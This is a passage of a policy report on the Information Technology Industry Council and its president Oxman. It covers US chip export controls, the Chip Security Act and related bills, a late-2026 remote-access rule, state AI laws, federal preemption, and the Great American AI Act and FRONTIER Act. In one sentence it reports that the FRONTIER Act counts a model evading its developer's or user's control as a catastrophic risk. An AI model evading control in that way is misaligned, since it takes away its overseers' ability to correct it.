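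Oxman opposed broad tariffs, especially on chipmaking equipment, because they would raise the cost of the manufacturing that the tax credit is meant to encourage. American factories depend on parts and materials from many countries, such as precision mirrors from allied suppliers and helium from Qatar. He did want Washington to work with the European Union and Japan on rules against Chinese subsidies.

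Oxman conceded that many of the obstacles to building faster were domestic. He asked for quicker environmental permits, a larger electricity grid and more federal money for technical education. These measures would probably do more for factory construction than any change in export policy. They are also compatible with tighter export controls, so Congress could accept almost all of them and still reject ITI's position on chips.

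When Representative Russell Fry asked how to balance AI goals against the price of cars and appliances, Oxman answered that new manufacturing would supply both advanced and everyday chips, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Hearing on the Semiconductor Ecosystem and Supply Chain*. His written testimony acknowledged an existing shortage of memory chips, which new factories could not relieve soon because they take years to build.

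#### The other witnesses

Charles Wessner of the Center for Strategic and International Studies agreed with much of this. According to Nimitz Tech's summary of his statement, he said that restrictions might only slow China's progress and that overly restrictive measures could hurt American firms. But he wanted the government to treat chips as a strategic industry rather than an ordinary commercial one, and to keep investing in it.

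Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University warned that a few large technology firms held too much market power and were investing in one another in a circular way, which could inflate demand for chips and put public investments at risk. Oxman's testimony does not address this problem, although his case for more factories assumes that the demand is real and will last. The warning is awkward for ITI, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Intel and Microsoft.

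Ramzanali also criticised the administration for cutting chip research and restructuring the CHIPS programmes. Broadband Breakfast reported that Oxman shared this criticism, but Oxman's written testimony praises the CHIPS Act and does not object to the cuts. Nimitz Tech attributes the criticism only to Ramzanali.

### Can China replace American chips abroad?

ITI's warning depends on Chinese companies having enough good chips to sell to customers blocked by American export controls. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in June 2026, gave reasons to doubt this. He cited an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against about 6.89 million on the American side. The higher Huawei figure is about 2% of the American one. He also wrote that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly called their limited access to advanced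 chips a major constraint.

These figures weaken ITI's case for the near term. In September 2025 ITI quoted a Chinese chip executive who expected output to stop being a problem as new capacity opened in 2026, the year Feith's estimate covers. If Chinese AI companies cannot get enough chips at home, Huawei has few to spare for customers in Malaysia or the Gulf.

ITI's argument is stronger over a longer period. Data centres and software can tie customers to a supplier for years, and a government that fears losing access to American chips has a reason to help a Chinese supplier improve. Controls may therefore preserve an American lead now and reduce American sales later. Which matters more depends heavily on how soon advanced AI will matter for security, a question that neither Oxman in his testimony nor ITI in its letters discusses.

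### The bills and the remote-access rule of late 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee did not take ITI's advice on chip tracking. It approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group. In January the committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2. That bill would write the existing limits on the most advanced chips into law and allow sales of other advanced chips only if they did not help an adversary's military or reduce American supply. A third bill, the MATCH Act, deals with chipmaking equipment, where allied controls are looser than American ones.

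By July the three bills were due to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Axios reported that ITI wrote to the Armed Services Committees around the start of September, asking them to remove all three. The White House also opposed the bills, Semafor reported. Supporters answered in a letter from the Foundation for American Innovation, *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, that legal sales to China were worsening a chip shortage for American and allied AI companies. Congress had still not settled the matter in early December.

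In *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Flynn repeated that tracking would make customers doubt American technology and that more staff and oversight for BIS would work better. More staff would help, but they would still need a way to find out where a chip went after it left the first buyer. Flynn also complained that Chinese developers were copying American models on a large scale by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. This is a real but separate problem for American AI companies, and dropping chip tracking would not help with it.

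In November BIS issued a rule on remote access without waiting for Congress. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, or to export them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that he said China had exploited for years.

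The rule is narrower than the Biden rule, which it formally rescinded, and in some respects close to what ITI had asked for. It names particular countries, exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, and spares American-owned companies in the five countries from the new licences if they meet reporting requirements. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments to follow over the next 60 days. Oxman had objected to the same procedure in January 2025.

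## State AI laws and a single federal standard, 2024 to 2026

ITI complained in 2018 about a "patchwork" of state privacy laws, and it made the same complaint about AI laws as states passed them. A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed (a floor) or stop them from adding anything (a ceiling). Oxman has asked for preemption that would set a ceiling on at least some matters.

### SB 1047 and the 2025 moratorium

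The first big fight over a state law for frontier models took place in California in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. Oxman and ITI appear to have stayed out of the public argument, but other business groups joined it. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition told legislators that no amendment could fix the bill and asked for "a national approach" instead.

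Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. He objected that it ignored "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Oxman had made much the same argument to senators a year earlier.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block most state AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell described two versions of the plan in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The Senate version made the same ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money.

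ITI worded its support for the Senate provision carefully. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a collection of supportive statements, ITI backed "the program" that would spend $500 million on AI infrastructure and asked for "a predictable national framework". The Consumer Technology Association, where Oxman once worked, asked senators to keep "the 10-year moratorium", as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. ITI's quoted words do not mention the moratorium, but the committee shortened the quotation, and the full statement may have mentioned it. ITI also urged senators to "prioritize the AI provision", which would have required any state that took the money to accept the moratorium.

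The Senate voted 99 to 1 in an overnight session to remove the moratorium (Duarte, 2025, *Senate Overwhelmingly Rejects AI Regulation Moratorium*). Cantwell and the Republican Marsha Blackburn sponsored the amendment. Cantwell said that Congress could not "just run over good state consumer protection laws" and that the vote gave senators time to write a national framework (IAPP, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). The Senate therefore clearly rejected a ban with no federal rules to replace the state ones, but the vote is weaker evidence of whether senators would accept preemption in a law that included federal rules.

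### The executive order of December 2025

In October 2025, ITI sent the White House science office detailed recommendations for a coordinated federal framework, according to Smith (2025) in *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation*. In November, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as Jung (2026) recounted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

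Oxman made his clearest statement on the subject on 10 December, the day before Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He urged Trump and Congress to create a "clear, preemptive national framework" so that "businesses of every size" could avoid "fifty different regulatory regimes", according to MLex. Most of that had to come from Congress, because a president generally cannot cancel state laws by executive order. The administration could challenge those laws in court and draft a legislative proposal.

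The Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, and on 20 March the White House published the legislative framework that the order had called for. In the four-page document, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to replace "fifty discordant" standards with one, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the Framework Does–and Does Not Do* describes preemption as the framework's main mechanism and adds that it is not a governance framework "in any technical or operational sense". The framework proposed the preemption Oxman had asked for, but little of the national standard that was supposed to come with it.

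### What the Great American AI Act would require

A fuller proposal came from two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a text for comment rather than a formal bill. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, its main duties would fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. Each would have to:

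- write, publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, protecting model weights and deciding when to put a model into use, including inside the company;
- report a critical safety incident to the federal government within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- hire a licensed outside organisation to audit its compliance.

Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. The report would cover the model's intended use, its risks and the steps taken to reduce them. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would protect employees who report violations of federal AI law.

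The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, would license the auditors and receive their reports. State attorneys general could also request the reports. The Biden administration had founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025.

The auditors would check whether a developer follows its own framework and judge whether that framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Without the second check, a company could pass every audit by promising very little. The arrangement still has a weakness, because each developer would choose and pay its own auditor. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent, but the draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, so an auditor that missed something serious might lose only its licence.

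### The three-year bar on state laws

The draft would preempt state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, and the preemption would expire three years after the act became law. States could still regulate how people and companies use and deploy AI, and could apply their general laws, such as those on fraud or product liability, to AI companies.

Some press accounts made the draft's bar on state laws sound much wider than it is. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) referred to "federal preemption of state regulation" without mentioning that the bar is limited to laws on model development. Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026), published by the investigative news site Sludge, said the draft would bar states from "enacting new AI regulations for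 three years". That description is too broad because it includes laws on the use of AI, and too narrow because it omits existing laws on model development, which the draft would also displace. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause accurately.

Shaw reported that more than 100 AI bills became law across 38 states in 2025, on subjects including algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and automated hiring. Laws on those subjects mostly concern uses of AI, and most would probably remain in force, while most state laws on the safety of frontier models would not.

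In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because of preemption that the paper called sweeping. That judgement is consistent with the preemption clause's narrow wording, because a clause can leave hundreds of state laws alone and still override the few that deal with catastrophic risk.

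It is also unclear where development ends and deployment begins, a question that the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raises. A state might require chatbots to handle conversations about suicide safely when the user is a child. This looks like a rule about a product in use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. Courts would have to decide, which could take much of the three years.

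### How ITI responded

Oxman praised the draft soon after its release and said ITI looked forward to working with Congress "to advance preemptive federal AI legislation", according to Shaw. TechNet, another technology trade association, welcomed the draft as a way to avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation".

Oxman's support for the draft fits poorly with ITI's earlier position. In 2023 he told senators to regulate high-risk uses rather than the technology. The draft does nearly the opposite. It places federal duties on companies based on the models they build and leaves most regulation of uses to the states. A bank that uses AI in lending could still face different rules in every state where it operates. The draft would therefore do little about the "fifty different regulatory regimes" Oxman mentioned in his December statement, except for frontier model developers. ITI may have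 seen the draft as a first step towards wider preemption, or its members that develop frontier models may have cared most about the part that covers them.

Oxman's quoted words also did not commit ITI to outside audits. ITI's AI Accountability Framework had introduced the idea of "auditability", which MeriTalk reported to mean that an organisation keeps records of its risk assessments. Keeping these records makes an audit possible but does not require one.

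A week after the draft appeared, Mike Flynn testified for ITI before the Senate Banking Committee. His written testimony is mostly about exports, investment and energy, and does not mention state AI laws or preemption. The omission may reflect the committee's business more than ITI's priorities. Flynn praised CAISI's work on assessing what frontier models can do, and asked Congress to write the office into law and increase its funding. The June draft would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029.

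Flynn also asked for a long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from legal risk when they share information about cyber threats. The draft would extend the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 to 2035. However, he warned that a rule on models also affects the market for chips, because it affects how cloud companies allocate computing power and plan data centres. This is a reason to consult widely before writing such a rule, though Flynn did not say which rules on models ITI would accept.

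### The trip to Austin

Four days before the draft appeared, about a dozen congressional aides returned from the ITI Institute's trip to Austin. Shaw reported that they attended tours, dinners and briefings with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The group included senior counsels from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to Majority Whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force. ITI appears not to have published a reply to the article.

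The timing does not show that the trip shaped the draft. Obernolte and Trahan are unlikely to have written much of a 269-page text in four days. The headline of Shaw's article calls the travellers "staffers drafting" the bill, but in the article Shaw wrote only that they came from committees and offices that would decide its fate. The draft also does not seem to give the industry everything it sought. Shaw wrote that ITI and its members had lobbied for voluntary safety standards and limits on developers' liability, but the draft contains compulsory audits and heavy fines.

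The trip still matters because these aides advise members on amendments and compromises after a draft appears, and they had just spent three days with companies that wanted Congress to override state laws. Consumer groups can rarely offer aides a similar trip.

### Is one national rule better?

Supporters of preemption say that conflicting state laws raise compliance costs and slow innovation. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's collection that a small company with a "paper-thin budget" could not keep up with a patchwork of rules. This is a reasonable concern about state laws on hiring, lending or chatbots, which can reach a small company in many states. It is a poor argument for the June draft, because the draft would leave most of those laws in place and a frontier developer with $500 million in revenue can afford lawyers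 in every state.

A better reason for one rule on model development is that a developer trains a model once and sells access to it everywhere, so it cannot sensibly build a different version for each state. The strictest state could in effect set the rule for the whole country, although voters elsewhere had no say in it. States could also require tests or reports whose small differences make no one safer.

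Opponents of preemption argue that it would leave people unprotected if Congress acts slowly or passes a weak law. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, made this case against the 2025 moratorium. According to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025), he said that Republicans had refused, at the industry's request, to move a bipartisan privacy law in 2024 and now wanted to leave states "powerless" against AI threats. ITI had been asking for a national privacy law since 2018, and Congress's failure to pass one supports Pallone's doubts about waiting for Congress to act.

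Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog group, also opposed the June draft. Shaw quoted its AI policy counsel, J.B. Branch, as saying the draft "strips states of their authority to respond to real harms consumers are experiencing". This objection would have been very strong against the moratorium, which covered automated decisions as well as models. It is weaker against the draft because states could still act on the many consumer harms that come from how companies deploy AI. It still has some merit where a state can prevent a harm only by changing how developers build the model.

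Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made a version of the objection that fits the draft better. He praised its attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By that test, preemption is acceptable if the federal duties are at least as strong as the state duties they replace. The three-year limit helps, since states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing more. But three years is a long time in frontier AI, and during that period a state could not respond to a danger in model development that the federal law had missed.

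### From the FRONTIER Act to ITI's own framework

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which builds on their draft. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) described it as a framework for transparency, oversight and incident reporting. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's or user's control, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The definition excludes risk from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Oxman praised the June draft, but ITI does not seem to have taken a public position on the bill itself.

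By then the leaders of the largest AI companies were asking for more oversight than ITI had sought. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They also proposed bodies that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to systems they judged too dangerous. OpenAI and Google were ITI members, and Anthropic was one until September. ITI also had to speak for chipmakers, cloud companies and software firms, whose interests in frontier regulation differ.

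Opponents of preemption also organised. On 16 September, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. ARI (2026) and the other signatories asked for safety standards that the government would set and enforce, with states free to add stronger rules.

The industry had little success with preemption that autumn. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that technology companies had lost the fight in both the Senate and Connecticut. Dille (2026) noted in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the Democrats were also due to take the majority in January.

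On 7 December ITI (2026) published *ITI Outlines New Federal Frontier AI Safety Framework*, a release addressed to the incoming Congress that presents the technology industry as proposing "a unified regulatory approach" to frontier AI. Its focus on frontier AI safety is a change from Oxman's 2023 statement, which did not discuss catastrophic risks. How far ITI has moved depends on which duties it would make compulsory, who would check compliance and what it would leave to the states. The June draft, existing state laws and the September letter differ on these questions.

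| | June 2026 draft | State frontier laws | September 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is mandatory | Developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks and report incidents | Developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Developers meet safety standards set by the government |
| Who checks | Auditors that CAISI licenses and developers hire | Independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Independent auditors |
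| What states may do | Regulate use and deployment, but not model development, for three years | Regulate both development and use | Add rules that go beyond the federal ones |

The state laws are already fairly close to the June draft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require them within 72 hours starting in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further in July and became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

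Oxman's statements of December 2025 and June 2026 both asked for preemption, though a "unified" approach could in principle mean a federal floor. If ITI still wants preemption, the Illinois audits are a useful minimum for Congress to compare its framework with. A federal law that displaced the audits without requiring its own would leave the largest developers with less outside scrutiny than they are due to face from 2028.
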